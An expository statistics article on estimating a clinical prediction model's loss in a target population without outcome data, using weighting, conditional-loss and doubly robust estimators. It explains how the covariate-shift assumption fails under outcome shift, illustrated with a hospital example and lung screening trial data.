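# Covariate-shift estimates of model performance when their assumptions fail

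## Estimating a model's error in a population with no outcome data

A prediction model uses characteristics that can be recorded today, such as a person's age or smoking history, to estimate an outcome that is not yet known. Medical risk models, a common kind, estimate the probability that a patient will die or fall ill within some period. Researchers measure their accuracy by comparing those probabilities with what happened to people whose outcomes are on record, but these people do not always belong to the population in which doctors will use the model. Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, note that researchers occasionally develop or evaluate a clinical model outside the intended population, often because the data were available or convenient. Outcomes in the intended population may not be known for years.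 Under certain assumptions, statisticians can still estimate the model's error there, using covariates (the recorded characteristics) from both populations and outcomes from only the population where they are known.

In *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, for example, Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022) used data from the National Lung Screening Trial, which compared lung cancer screening by computerised tomography (CT) and by chest X-ray. The trial enrolled participants from 2002 to 2004 and followed them until the end of 2009. Using the CT arm, the researchers built a logistic regression that estimates the probability of a lung cancer diagnosis within six years from age, body mass index, race, education, any earlier cancer and several measures of smoking. They wanted to estimate its accuracy among all American adults who meet the trial's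 entry criteria, roughly heavy smokers and recent quitters aged 55 to 74.

Trial participants were less ethnically and racially diverse than that national population, and more educated. They were probably also younger, since *Comparing Lung Cancer Screening Strategies in a Nationally Representative US Population* reports a median age of 60 in the trial and 63 among screening-eligible adults nationally. Morrison and colleagues took the national population's covariates from the 2009–2010 round of the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which included 189 eligible people with complete data. NHANES does not follow respondents over time, so it contains no later diagnoses. Outcomes can also be missing because establishing them requires a specialised assessment, or because follow-up is too incomplete to record more than a few events, as Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh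 (2021) note in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*.

### The quantity to estimate

The population that supplies both covariates and outcomes is the source population, P. The population in which doctors will use the model is the target population, Q. Let X stand for a person's covariates, let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let f(X) be the model's predicted probability. A loss is a number that measures how far a prediction fell from the outcome. For probabilities a common choice is squared error,

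L = (Y − f(X))²,

and its average over a sample is the Brier score. A prediction of 0.4 has a loss of 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it does not. The target risk is the average loss in the target population,

R_Q = E_Q[(Y − f(X))²],

where E_Q means an average over Q. The source risk R_P is the same average over P, and source outcomes are enough to estimate it directly. None of this requires f to be a good model, and the methods below also work for other losses that depend on one prediction and one outcome at a time, such as absolute error.

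In a simple example, a model predicts emergency admission to hospital within a year from one covariate, chronic illness, with x = 1 for patients who have one and x = 0 for the rest. Chronically ill patients make up 20% of the source population and 60% of the target. The model predicts 0.1 for x = 0 and 0.4 for x = 1, which are exactly the two groups' admission rates in the source.

| | x = 0 | x = 1 |
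|---|---|---|
| Share of source population | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of target population | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Model's prediction f(x) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Outcome rate in source | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Conditional loss in source, h_P(x) | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Density ratio w(x), target share over source share | 0.5 | 3 |

The conditional loss h_P(x) is the model's expected loss among source cases with covariates x, and h_Q(x) is its counterpart in the target. If r(x) is the outcome rate among those cases, then under squared error

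h(x) = r(x)(1 − r(x)) + (f(x) − r(x))².

The first term comes from the unpredictability of the event, and the second is the penalty for predicting the wrong probability. Hoessly (2025) calculates both in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. For an event with probability 0.1, predicting exactly 0.1 still gives an expected loss of 0.09, and being off by 0.1 adds only 0.01.

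In the example, the second term is zero. The source risk is 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.120. If admission rates within the two groups are the same in the target, the target risk is 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.180, which is 50% higher although every prediction is as accurate as before. The target has more patients whose outcomes are hard to predict, since the expected loss of a perfect prediction rises from 0 when the admission rate is 0 to a maximum of 0.25 when it is one half. For this reason, Hoessly warns against comparing Brier scores across datasets with different outcome frequencies.

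Steingrimsson and colleagues call a covariate like chronic illness a prediction error modifier because the model's loss varies with it. A population with a different distribution of that covariate therefore has a different risk, and the source risk can be too high or too low as an estimate of it. In the example, the source risk is too low by a third. In a simulation by Morrison and colleagues, with ten covariates and a logistic regression of the wrong form, it was 12% below the target risk.

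### From source outcomes to target risk

Two assumptions connect the source outcomes to the target risk. The covariate-shift assumption is that the outcome mechanism, meaning the distribution of Y given X, is the same in both populations. If it holds, chronically ill patients have the same 40% admission rate in the target as in the source. For a yes-or-no outcome, the assumption only requires equal rates at every x. For a continuous outcome, equal averages at every x are not enough when the loss is squared error, as Steingrimsson and colleagues point out, because the loss also depends on how widely outcomes scatter around the average.

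The covariates in this assumption may include some that the model ignores. Morrison and colleagues explicitly allow f to use only a subset of X. If income affects admission and both samples record it, an analyst can include it in X even though the model doesn't use it. The assumption then has to hold only among patients with the same income.

The other assumption, overlap, is that every covariate pattern found in the target can also occur in the source. If the source had contained no chronically ill patients, there would be no source outcomes for estimating the model's error in the 60% of the target who are chronically ill.

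With both assumptions in place the argument takes two steps. The first goes through the population one covariate pattern at a time. The target risk is the average of h_Q(x) over the target's covariates. Once the model is fixed, the loss at a given x depends only on Y, so equal outcome mechanisms give h_Q(x) = h_P(x), and overlap ensures that h_P(x) exists wherever the average needs it. Hence

R_Q = E_Q[h_Q(X)] = E_Q[h_P(X)].

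The last expression contains source outcomes and target covariates, and no target outcomes. The second step changes the population over which the average runs. Write p(x) and q(x) for how common x is in the source and in the target, and w(x) = q(x)/p(x) for the density ratio. Since q(x) = p(x)w(x),

E_Q[h_P(X)] = Σ q(x) h_P(x) = Σ p(x) w(x) h_P(x) = E_P[w(X) L],

with integrals in place of sums when the covariates are continuous. The target risk is now a weighted average of losses in the source.

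Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, observe that the overlap assumption can be tested in principle, though this becomes difficult with many covariates. The other assumption, that the outcome mechanism is the same in both populations, cannot be tested from these data because they include no outcomes from the target population.

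Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows why by comparing covariate shift with label shift, in which outcomes become more or less frequent while the covariates of people with a given outcome keep the same distribution. The same source data and target covariates can arise under either kind of shift, with different errors in the target. In such cases, a method that recovers the right error under one kind of shift must get it wrong under the other. In the hospital example, an analyst who sees only the target's covariates cannot tell whether its chronically ill patients had an admission rate of 40% or some other rate.

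The setup also assumes that outcomes are recorded for a representative sample of the source population. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) study hospitals where this assumption fails. In intensive care records, a raised level of troponin (a protein that signals heart damage) appears only if a clinician ordered the test. Ulichney and Coston also assume that, among patients with the same covariates, the decision to test is unrelated to the outcome. They then divide each recorded loss by the probability that a patient with those covariates has a recorded outcome.

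They then ran simulations using real patients' covariates, with older patients having a higher risk and fewer recorded outcomes. An estimator that corrected only for covariate shift gave estimates that were too high in every target hospital, and its error grew as the recording of outcomes depended more strongly on the covariates. When source outcomes are complete, the extra correction disappears and their two expressions for the target risk reduce to the two derived above.

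### The weighting estimator

Suppose an analyst has n_P source cases with covariates and outcomes, and n_Q target cases with covariates only. The functions w and h_P are unknown. Statisticians call them nuisance functions because the analyst estimates them only in order to estimate the target risk. A hat marks an estimate.

The weighting estimator copies the last expression of the derivation:

R̂_W = (1/n_P) Σ ŵ(X_i) L_i, summing over source cases.

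Weighting requires an estimate of the density ratio w but no model of the loss. Work on covariate shift first used this ratio to fit models. Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) deals with samples whose covariates are distributed differently from the population's, as in surveys and designed experiments. If the model has the wrong form, the best weight for each observation in large samples is the density ratio, but equal weights are best if the form is right.

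Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, extended the weighting to evaluation. Cross-validation repeatedly fits a model on part of the data and measures its loss on the part left out, and they multiplied each left-out loss by the density ratio w. They used the change of population shown above to prove that the result is an almost unbiased estimate of the target risk. The proof holds for any loss and any way of fitting the model, if w is known.

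They also compared cross-validation with and without weights in a simulation where the 150 source points were centred on 1 and the target on 2. Each version chose among several fits of a straight line to a curved function. The fits chosen without weights had an average target error of 0.356, compared with 0.077 for those chosen with weights and 0.069 for those chosen using the target error itself. Errors grew only slightly when the densities had to be estimated from data, but the simulation had only one covariate.

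With many covariates, it is hard to estimate two densities and divide one by the other. Morrison and colleagues instead pool the two samples and model the probability that a case with covariates x belongs to the source. They then multiply the odds of belonging to the target by n_P/n_Q to get ŵ(x). If each sample has 1,000 hospital patients and matches its population's shares exactly, there are 200 source and 600 target patients at x = 1, so the odds are 3. At x = 0 there are 800 source and 400 target patients, so the odds are 0.5. Doubling the target sample would double both odds but halve n_P/n_Q, leaving ŵ(x) unchanged.

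Of the 800 source patients without a chronic illness, 80 are admitted, with a loss of 0.81 each, and 720 are not, with a loss of 0.01 each, for a total of 72. Of the 200 with a chronic illness, 80 are admitted, with a loss of 0.36 each, and 120 are not, with a loss of 0.16 each, for a total of 48. The unweighted average is the source risk, (72 + 48)/1,000 = 0.120. The weighted average is (0.5 × 72 + 3 × 48)/1,000 = 0.180. The patients with a chronic illness are a fifth of the source sample but contribute four fifths of the weighted estimate, so an unusual run of outcomes among them would change it a good deal.

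### The conditional-loss and doubly robust estimators

The conditional-loss estimator follows the derivation only as far as its first step:

R̂_CL = (1/n_Q) Σ ĥ(X_j), summing over target cases.

Here the analyst learns from the source how the loss depends on the covariates, predicts the loss for every target case and averages the predictions. This requires no density ratio. With a yes-or-no outcome and squared error, the analyst only has to model the outcome rate r(x) in the source and can then calculate h(x) from its formula. In the example, ĥ is 0.09 for 400 target patients and 0.24 for 600, so the estimated average loss is again (400 × 0.09 + 600 × 0.24)/1,000 = 0.180.

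Morrison and colleagues, who introduced that estimator, arrived at it as a special case of a doubly robust one that uses both nuisance functions:

R̂_DR = (1/n_Q) Σ ĥ(X_j) + (1/n_P) Σ ŵ(X_i)(L_i − ĥ(X_i)),

where the first sum runs over target cases and the second over source cases. The second sum is a correction. It compares the losses that occurred in the source with the losses that ĥ predicts there, and weights the differences to reflect the target. Setting ĥ to zero everywhere leaves the weighting estimator, and setting ŵ to zero leaves the conditional-loss estimator.

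In the example, the observed losses in each group average what ĥ predicts, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 0.180. If ĥ were wrong, the correction would reflect the error. This is roughly why the estimator tolerates one misspecified nuisance model, meaning one that does not approach the true function however much data it gets. The estimator does not correct for a difference between the source and target outcome mechanisms. If admission rates in the target's two groups differ from those in the source, all three estimators still give 0.180, whatever the true target risk is.

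### Why the model needs separate data

All of the formulas treat f as fixed before the evaluation begins. If the analyst computes source losses on the same cases used to build f, the losses are too small because f has been fitted to chance features of those outcomes. Weighting does not correct this. It multiplies the loss at x = 1, which is already too small, by 3, so the estimated target loss is also too small. A regression of the losses on the covariates has the same bias.

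Scoring a model on the cases used to fit it can greatly overstate its performance. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fitted a model for death after injury to samples from a trial of 20,207 patients. Ten of the model's fourteen predictors were pure noise. They measured performance with the c statistic, which is how well a model separates people who have the event from people who do not (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The c statistic was 0.815 on the full data. In small samples, the c statistic on the cases used for fitting ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and averaged well above 0.815.

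The simplest remedy is to split the source sample at random, fit the model on one part and evaluate it on the other. Collins and colleagues advise against this in small and moderate datasets because it leaves too few cases for fitting and for evaluation. They prefer cross-validation or the bootstrap, which refits the model to many resampled copies of the data. The weighted cross-validation of Sugiyama and colleagues is another alternative. A model built on other data needs none of these remedies, because the whole source sample can be used to evaluate it.

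### The lung cancer estimates

The trial's CT arm was large enough for Morrison and colleagues to fit their model on half of its 25,825 participants and use the other half, together with the 189 NHANES respondents, to estimate the Brier score in the national population. NHANES deliberately oversamples some groups, so they also weighted its respondents to restore the national proportions. The weighting estimate was 0.052 (standard error 0.0075), the conditional-loss estimate was 0.049 (0.0049), and the doubly robust estimate was 0.049 (0.0067). All three were substantially higher than the unadjusted score from the trial.

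The agreement is mildly reassuring about the nuisance models. The weighting estimate depends only on ŵ and the conditional-loss estimate only on ĥ, so a large error in either model would probably have made the two estimates differ noticeably. Smaller errors could have gone undetected, since the standard errors are 10 to 14% of the estimates. The agreement is not evidence for the covariate-shift assumption, because all three estimates rely on it.

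The researchers also checked the estimates against known outcomes by dividing the trial's own participants into an artificial source and an artificial target. The three estimates came close to the score computed from the target's real outcomes, and the unadjusted score did not. But the researchers divided the participants so that the assumption held. There is reason to doubt that it holds between the trial and the country at large, because the trial offered CT scans to everyone in that arm, and scans find some cancers earlier than symptoms would. A smoker of the same age and history who never has a scan may well be less likely to receive a diagnosis within six years.

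## The bias when outcomes depend on covariates differently in the target

If smokers who never have a CT scan are less likely to receive a lung cancer diagnosis than trial participants with the same covariates, the trial and the country have different outcome mechanisms. Statisticians call such a difference an outcome shift, and machine-learning researchers usually call it concept shift, concept drift or Y|X shift. To see what it does on its own, suppose that the analyst has unlimited data and knows both nuisance functions, w and h_P, exactly. All three estimators then give E_Q[h_P(X)], which is the loss the model would have if target patients had the same outcome rates as source patients with the same covariates. The target risk is E_Q[h_Q(X)], so the estimates miss it by

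R_Q − E_Q[h_P(X)] = E_Q[h_Q(X) − h_P(X)].

When this gap is positive, the model performs worse in the target than the estimate suggests.

### The gap for the Brier score

Under squared error, a prediction f(x) has a loss of (1 − f(x))² if the event happens and f(x)² if it does not. The difference between the two is 1 − 2f(x), so the conditional loss is a straight line in the outcome rate:

h(x) = f(x)² + r(x)(1 − 2f(x)).

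Write r_P and r_Q for the outcome rates in the source and the target. The term f(x)² is the same in both populations and drops out of the difference, which leaves

R_Q − E_Q[h_P(X)] = E_Q[(1 − 2f(X))(r_Q(X) − r_P(X))].

For predictions below 0.5, the estimate is too low if the event is more common in the target than in similar source patients, and too high if it is less common. Above 0.5, the directions are reversed. Lung cancer is uncommon, so nearly all of the trial model's predictions should be far below 0.5. If diagnoses are rarer in the country than among similar trial participants, the estimates of about 0.05 are too high, by almost 0.01 for each percentage point of difference.

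Because of the factor 1 − 2f(x), the Brier score also changes little when the event rate shifts among patients with predictions near 0.5, even though those predictions may be badly wrong. If the event becomes 10 percentage points more common in a group with a prediction of 0.05, the group's average loss rises by 0.09. With a prediction of 0.45 it rises by only 0.01, and with a prediction of exactly 0.5 the loss is always 0.25.

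The same formula holds for other losses, with 1 − 2f(x) replaced by the loss when the event happens minus the loss when it does not. For classification error with a cut-off of 0.5, that difference is 1 or −1, so a given change in outcome rates contributes as much bias, in size, at predictions near 0.5 as at any other prediction. For the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, the difference is 4.6 at a prediction of 0.01. A small change in outcome rates among the patients with the lowest predictions can therefore cause a large bias.

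### Different admission rates in the hospital example

The model predicts 0.4 for chronically ill patients, who make up 60% of the target. Suppose their admission rate is 0.4 in the source and 0.6 in the target. Their average loss is then higher in the target by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the target risk is 0.180 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.204, but all three estimates stay at 0.180.

If the chronically ill patients' admission rate in the target is 0.05, the target risk is 0.138. Adjustment correctly raises the estimate above the source risk of 0.120, but the adjusted estimate is too high by 0.042, while the unadjusted one is too low by only 0.018. With these numbers, the unadjusted estimate is more accurate whenever that admission rate is below 0.15.

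| Target admission rate, x = 0 | Target admission rate, x = 1 | Target risk | Error of adjusted estimate (0.180) | Error of source risk (0.120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.180 | 0 | −0.060 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.204 | −0.024 | −0.084 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.138 | +0.042 | −0.018 |
| 0.025 | 0.6 | 0.180 | 0 | −0.060 |

When the admission rate among the chronically ill is 0.05, the model predicts eight times as many admissions as occur in that group, yet the group's average loss falls from 0.24 to 0.17. The part of the loss due to the unpredictability of admission drops from 0.24 to 0.0475, which more than offsets the penalty of 0.1225 for predicting the wrong probability. A Brier score lower than the estimate therefore does not show that the model suits the target.

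In the table's last row, admissions are more common among the chronically ill and less common among everyone else, and the two contributions to the gap, 0.024 and −0.024, cancel. The estimate is so exactly right, even though the predictions are wrong in both groups. An analyst who later found that the target's true Brier score matched the estimate could not conclude that the outcome mechanisms were the same.

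### Larger samples

A confidence interval accounts for chance variation around the value that an estimate approaches as data accumulate. Under outcome shift, that value is not the target risk, so more data narrow the interval around the wrong value. In the case where the target risk is 0.204, if the analyst knows the density ratio exactly, a typical 95% interval from the weighting estimator runs from 0.117 to 0.243 with 100 source patients, and roughly 88% of such intervals contain the target risk. With 1,000 patients, the typical interval runs from 0.160 to 0.200, and about a third contain the target risk. With 10,000, it runs from 0.174 to 0.186, and almost none do.

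A simulation in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts* (Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha, 2026) showed a similar pattern. It estimated how common an outcome was in a target population, using a rough score available in every population and correcting it with outcomes from other populations. The weights used the exact density ratios, so they contained no error. The outcome depended on how many of four covariates exceeded a threshold, and the researchers controlled how much this threshold varied between populations. When it was the same everywhere, the weighted estimator's intervals had close to their stated coverage (the share of repeated samples in which an interval contains the true value). When it varied, a bias remained whatever the weights. With the largest variation, intervals had to be about equally long for every estimator, weighted or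 not, to reach their stated coverage, and beyond a certain point more data hardly shortened them.

Their remedy requires several earlier populations with known outcomes. The analyst measures how far the estimates missed in those populations and widens the new interval to match. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues tried this on reader comments from 25 online publications, using a text classifier's scores to estimate the share of toxic comments at each. The original intervals overlapped with intervals from human labels at 64% of the publications, and the widened ones at 96%. Widening increased the average width from half that of the human-label intervals to 1.3 times it. The original intervals also made no correction for covariate shift, which may have caused some of their misses. The method also assumes that the next population will resemble the earlier ones.

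### Why covariates cannot reveal the gap

The gap depends on r_Q, and neither sample contains any information about r_Q. Without an assumption about the outcome mechanism, the hospital data are compatible with any target risk from 0.100 (if no one needs admission) to 0.540 (if everyone does).

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* proves in general that some such assumption is necessary. A method can determine the target accuracy of every possible classifier only if the source data, the target covariates and the analyst's assumptions together determine the target's entire outcome mechanism. If two different mechanisms fit the data, some classifier has a different accuracy under each, and the data cannot show which accuracy is right. Estimating accuracy is in this sense as hard as finding the best predictor for the target. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues had already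 shown in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010) that no method can find that predictor from labelled source data and unlabelled target data without further assumptions.

The proof does not rule out that the estimate for a particular model is right by luck, as in the last row of the table, but the analyst cannot tell from the data when this happens.

The estimated target risk can depend heavily on whether we assume covariate shift or label shift. Suppose that only 30% of target patients are chronically ill. Under covariate shift, the target risk is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.135. Under label shift, half of the admitted patients and one in seven of the others are chronically ill, as in the source. An overall share of 30% then requires an admission rate of 44%. Admitted patients have an average loss of 0.585 and the others 0.031, so the target risk is 0.44 × 0.585 + 0.56 × 0.031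 = 0.275, about twice the covariate-shift estimate from the same data.

Covariates can sometimes rule out an assumption. In the original target, 60% of patients are chronically ill. Label shift alone cannot explain this, because the share would be only 50% even if every patient needed admission. But this does not establish covariate shift, since the outcome rates could have changed in many other ways.

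*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) uses a less restrictive assumption. It allows the outcome and a few covariates to change together, provided the remaining covariates keep the same distribution among people who match on the outcome and those few covariates. The data can again determine the model's performance under this assumption, but the analyst needs some reason to believe the assumption holds.

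### Where outcome shift comes from

Such reasons have to come from knowledge of how the two populations arose and how each dataset recorded them. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018) reach this conclusion in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, which addresses the closely related problem of estimating a treatment's effect among people outside a trial. They call the assumption that trial participants and non-participants with the same covariates have the same average outcomes "strong and untestable". They show that a weaker assumption is enough to estimate the difference between two treatments. If everyone outside the trial has a 10-point higher risk under either treatment, that difference is unchanged. But a prediction model's error depends on the outcome rates themselves, so the same increase would change it.

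**An omitted covariate.** Two populations can have different outcome rates at the same x because they differ in something that X leaves out. Suppose that in both populations, chronically ill patients have an admission rate of 0.3 if their illness is mild and 0.7 if it is severe. If a quarter of them have severe illness in the source and three quarters in the target, their overall rates are 0.4 and 0.6, and the target risk is 0.204. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) calls this latent covariate shift and contrasts it with explainable covariate shift, in which the recorded covariates account for the whole difference between the populations. This cause has a simpler fix than the others, because if both samples record severity, the analyst can add it to X and all three estimators will approach 0.204.

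**Selection that depends on the outcome.** Suppose the source is a study that recruited from the target population. Of every 1,000 chronically ill people, 600 will need admission within the year. If 20% of those 600 join the study and 45% of the other 400 do, the study contains 120 who will need admission and 180 who will not, so its admission rate is 0.4. A future admission cannot influence the decision to join, but frailty could both discourage someone from joining and lead to an admission later. Dahabreh and colleagues divide recruitment into eligibility rules, invitations and the decision to take part, and this kind of selection could occur at any of these stages.

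Steingrimsson and colleagues use Bayes' rule to connect selection with outcome shift. Pool the two samples, and write Q(y | x) and P(y | x) for the probability of outcome y at x in the target and in the source. Then

odds(target | x, y) = odds(target | x) × Q(y | x) / P(y | x).

If the outcome mechanisms are the same, the last factor is 1, and the outcome gives no further information about which population a person came from. In the example, a chronically ill patient's odds of coming from the target are multiplied by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 if the patient needs admission and by 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67 if not. Every outcome shift can be written in this form, whatever caused it, so the equation cannot show whether people selected themselves. The omitted severity covariate, for example, gives the same factors.

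A related problem can arise within the source. Ulichney and Coston's correction for missing test results fails if clinicians order the test for patients who look unwell in ways the records do not capture. The recorded outcomes then overstate r_P, so the estimated target risk is wrong even if outcomes depend on covariates in the same way in both populations.

**Changed measurement or labelling.** Suppose the true admission rate of chronically ill patients is 0.4 in both populations, but most of those in the target go to a specialist hospital whose records are kept elsewhere. If the target's database captures one in eight of their admissions, the recorded rate is 0.05. The model's error is 0.138 against the database and 0.180 against actual admissions. The estimate is correct for actual admissions, but a later comparison with the database would wrongly suggest that it is inaccurate.

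Errors in the covariates can move the estimated risk in the opposite direction from the true risk. Suppose that the target's records miss a third of the chronic illnesses, but no patient's health or care has changed. The group recorded as x = 1 shrinks from 60% to 40% of patients, and a third of the group recorded as x = 0 is now chronically ill, which doubles that group's admission rate from 0.1 to 0.2. The estimated target risk falls to 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.150 because the population appears healthier. The true target risk rises to 0.198 because the model now predicts 0.1 for many patients whose probability of admission is 0.4. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) addresses this combination of population change and poor data quality, which most research on estimating performance without outcomes leaves out.

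Dahabreh and colleagues also assume that taking part in a trial does not itself affect outcomes, as it would if people looked after themselves better because researchers were watching (a Hawthorne effect). Care can also differ between populations. If the target hospital sends nurses to visit chronically ill patients at home, their admission rate might fall from 0.4 to 0.05. If doctors use the model to choose whom to visit, the estimate of 0.180 could be correct for the target before the model comes into use and wrong afterwards, because the visits reduced admissions.

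### Estimators that use the model's confidence

Machine-learning researchers have developed estimators that rely on the model's own probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, the event happens in 40% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.4. A calibrated classifier's probabilities imply how often it will be wrong, so averaging them over the target estimates its accuracy without any outcomes from the target. But a model calibrated in the source is often not calibrated elsewhere, even under covariate shift.

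Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, try to repair this with probabilistic adaptive performance estimation (PAPE). The analyst estimates the density ratio as the weighting estimator does, then uses the weighted source data to fit a curve from model score to outcome rate. Applying the curve to each target case's score gives an expected loss, and the average of these losses is the estimate. In the hospital example, the curve maps scores of 0.1 and 0.4 to rates of 0.1 and 0.4, and the estimate is 0.180, the same as the conditional-loss estimator's.

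The outcome rates in the curve come from the source, so PAPE has the same bias under outcome shift. Białek and colleagues derive an exact formula for its error. The formula sums, over all scores, the product of three quantities: the share of target cases with that score, those cases' true outcome rate minus the rate on the curve, and the loss when the event happens minus the loss when it does not. If chronically ill patients have an admission rate of 0.6, the error is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024, as before. Białek and colleagues state that PAPE "will not work under concept shift".

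They compared PAPE with other methods on more than 900 combinations of models and datasets from United States census data. They measured errors in units of the chance variation in a sample of 2,000 cases. For accuracy, the average error was 0.97 with PAPE, 1.04 with density-ratio weighting and 1.62 when they assumed that accuracy had not changed. The last figure would have been about 0.8 if accuracy had varied only by chance. PAPE's advantage over weighting is modest. They grouped the results by how much performance changed, without separating covariate shift from outcome shift, so the results do not show how much worse PAPE does when outcome rates change.

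*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* introduced average thresholded confidence, a method that does not require calibrated probabilities. The analyst finds a confidence threshold such that the share of source cases below it equals the model's error rate in the source. The share of target cases below the same threshold is the estimated error rate in the target. On many image and text datasets, the estimate was within a few percentage points of the true error rate, and the method generally did better than the others tested. But it uses only the covariates from the target, so a change in how outcomes depend on them cannot affect the estimate.

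Average thresholded confidence can also fail when the covariate-shift assumption holds. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* describes an artificial problem in which one covariate determines the outcome and another is merely correlated with it. The method estimates accuracy correctly when only that correlation changes. It overstates accuracy when the target has a narrower range of the covariate that determines the outcome, even though the outcome still depends on the covariates in the same way and every target case could have occurred in the source. The method therefore relies on an assumption that is different from the weighting estimator's but no weaker.

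Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, tested confidence-based methods under a deliberate outcome shift. They used a classifier that detects pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. In the original data, 38% of the images showed an effusion. They repeatedly drew test sets of 1,000 images in which this share ranged from 5% to 95%, sampling at random from the images with an effusion and from those without. This is label shift, and by Bayes' rule it changes the probability of effusion for any image that doesn't make the diagnosis certain. An image with a 50% probability of effusion in the original data has a probability of about 8% when the overall share is 5%, and about 97% when it is 95%.

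At the original 38%, average thresholded confidence and a method based on the change in average confidence gave estimates very close to the classifier's true performance. The estimates became less accurate as the share moved away from 38%. The errors were largest for measures that depend on how common the condition is, such as accuracy and the proportion of positive results that are correct. The method that assumes the model's probabilities are correct was accurate only where those probabilities were well calibrated.

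In a second experiment, Flühmann and colleagues added white bars to the images, mostly those with an effusion, so that the classifier learned to rely on the bars. They then varied how often the bars matched the diagnosis. The estimates fell as the classifier's performance fell, but they were still too optimistic when the bars were usually misleading. The researchers call this covariate shift, which is strictly correct only if the diagnosis can be determined from the rest of each image. When the rest of an image is ambiguous, a bar makes an effusion more likely in the source but can make it less likely in the target, so some of the excess optimism may come from outcome shift.

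They also trained classifiers on each of three public X-ray collections and tested them on the other two. The average error in estimated accuracy was 0.7 percentage points on new images from the same collection and about 5 points on images from the others. They did not measure how the collections differed, so it is unclear how much of the increase was due to outcome shift.

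## The doubly robust estimate when one of its two fitted models is wrong

Besides outcome shift, bias can come from misspecifying either of the two models an analyst fits to data, one for the density ratio and one for the conditional loss. To isolate this problem, suppose for now that outcomes depend on covariates in the same way in both populations.

### The error as a product

Let ŵ and ĥ stand for the functions that the two fitted models approach as data accumulate, whether right or wrong. The doubly robust estimate then approaches

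E_Q[ĥ(X)] + E_P[ŵ(X)(L − ĥ(X))].

Under the covariate-shift assumption the target risk is E_Q[h_P(X)], so the first term misses it by E_Q[ĥ(X) − h_P(X)]. Weighting by the true density ratio turns this into an average over the source, −E_P[w(X)(h_P(X) − ĥ(X))]. The second term is the correction. Source losses at a given x average h_P(x), so the correction equals E_P[ŵ(X)(h_P(X) − ĥ(X))]. Adding the two gives

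error = E_P[(ŵ(X) − w(X))(h_P(X) − ĥ(X))].

The bias of the doubly robust estimate depends on the product of the error in the weight and the error in the predicted loss at each covariate pattern. This product is zero everywhere if either the weights or the predicted losses are right everywhere. When the predicted losses are right, the weights do not matter because there is no prediction error to correct.

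*Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (Burman, Gamalo and colleagues, 2026) proves essentially the same identity for a related problem, estimating a treatment's effect in patients outside a trial. The identity is exact, so it holds for errors of any size, and it also holds regardless of how the analyst obtained the weights.

The errors of the two simple estimators are special cases of the doubly robust estimator's error. Setting ĥ to zero gives the weighting estimator, whose error is E_P[(ŵ(X) − w(X))h_P(X)]. Setting ŵ to zero gives the conditional-loss estimator, whose error is E_Q[ĥ(X) − h_P(X)]. Each simple estimator therefore fixes one function at zero, which is almost certainly wrong, and its accuracy depends entirely on the other function.

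A weight error also shifts the estimate more when it multiplies the whole loss than when it multiplies only the part that ĥ failed to predict. If every fitted weight in the hospital example is 10% too large, the weighting estimate is 0.198 instead of 0.180. A doubly robust estimate with the same weights is 0.186, even if the loss model predicts 0.12 for everyone.

### Leaving out chronic illness

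If the analyst leaves chronic illness out of both fitted models, the model that predicts which sample a patient belongs to gives every patient the same odds, so every fitted weight is 1. The loss model predicts the source average of 0.12 for everyone. The weighting estimator then takes the unweighted source average, and the conditional-loss estimator averages 0.12 over the target, so both return 0.120.

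If the loss model leaves out chronic illness but the weights are right, the doubly robust estimate starts at 0.120. Source losses are 0.03 below the prediction for patients without a chronic illness and 0.12 above it for those with one. The correction is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 × (−0.03) + 0.2 × 3 × 0.12 = 0.060, which brings the estimate to 0.180. If only the weights are wrong, the estimate starts at 0.180 and the correction averages zero. If both are wrong, the correction is 0.8 × (−0.03) + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0, so the estimate stays at 0.120.

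| Fitted weights | Fitted losses | Weighting | Conditional-loss | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| All 1 | Right | 0.120 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Right | All 0.12 | 0.180 | 0.120 | 0.180 |
| All 1 | All 0.12 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.120 |

In the last row, all three estimates agree but are wrong. Such agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the fitted models are correct when the same omission could have affected both models.

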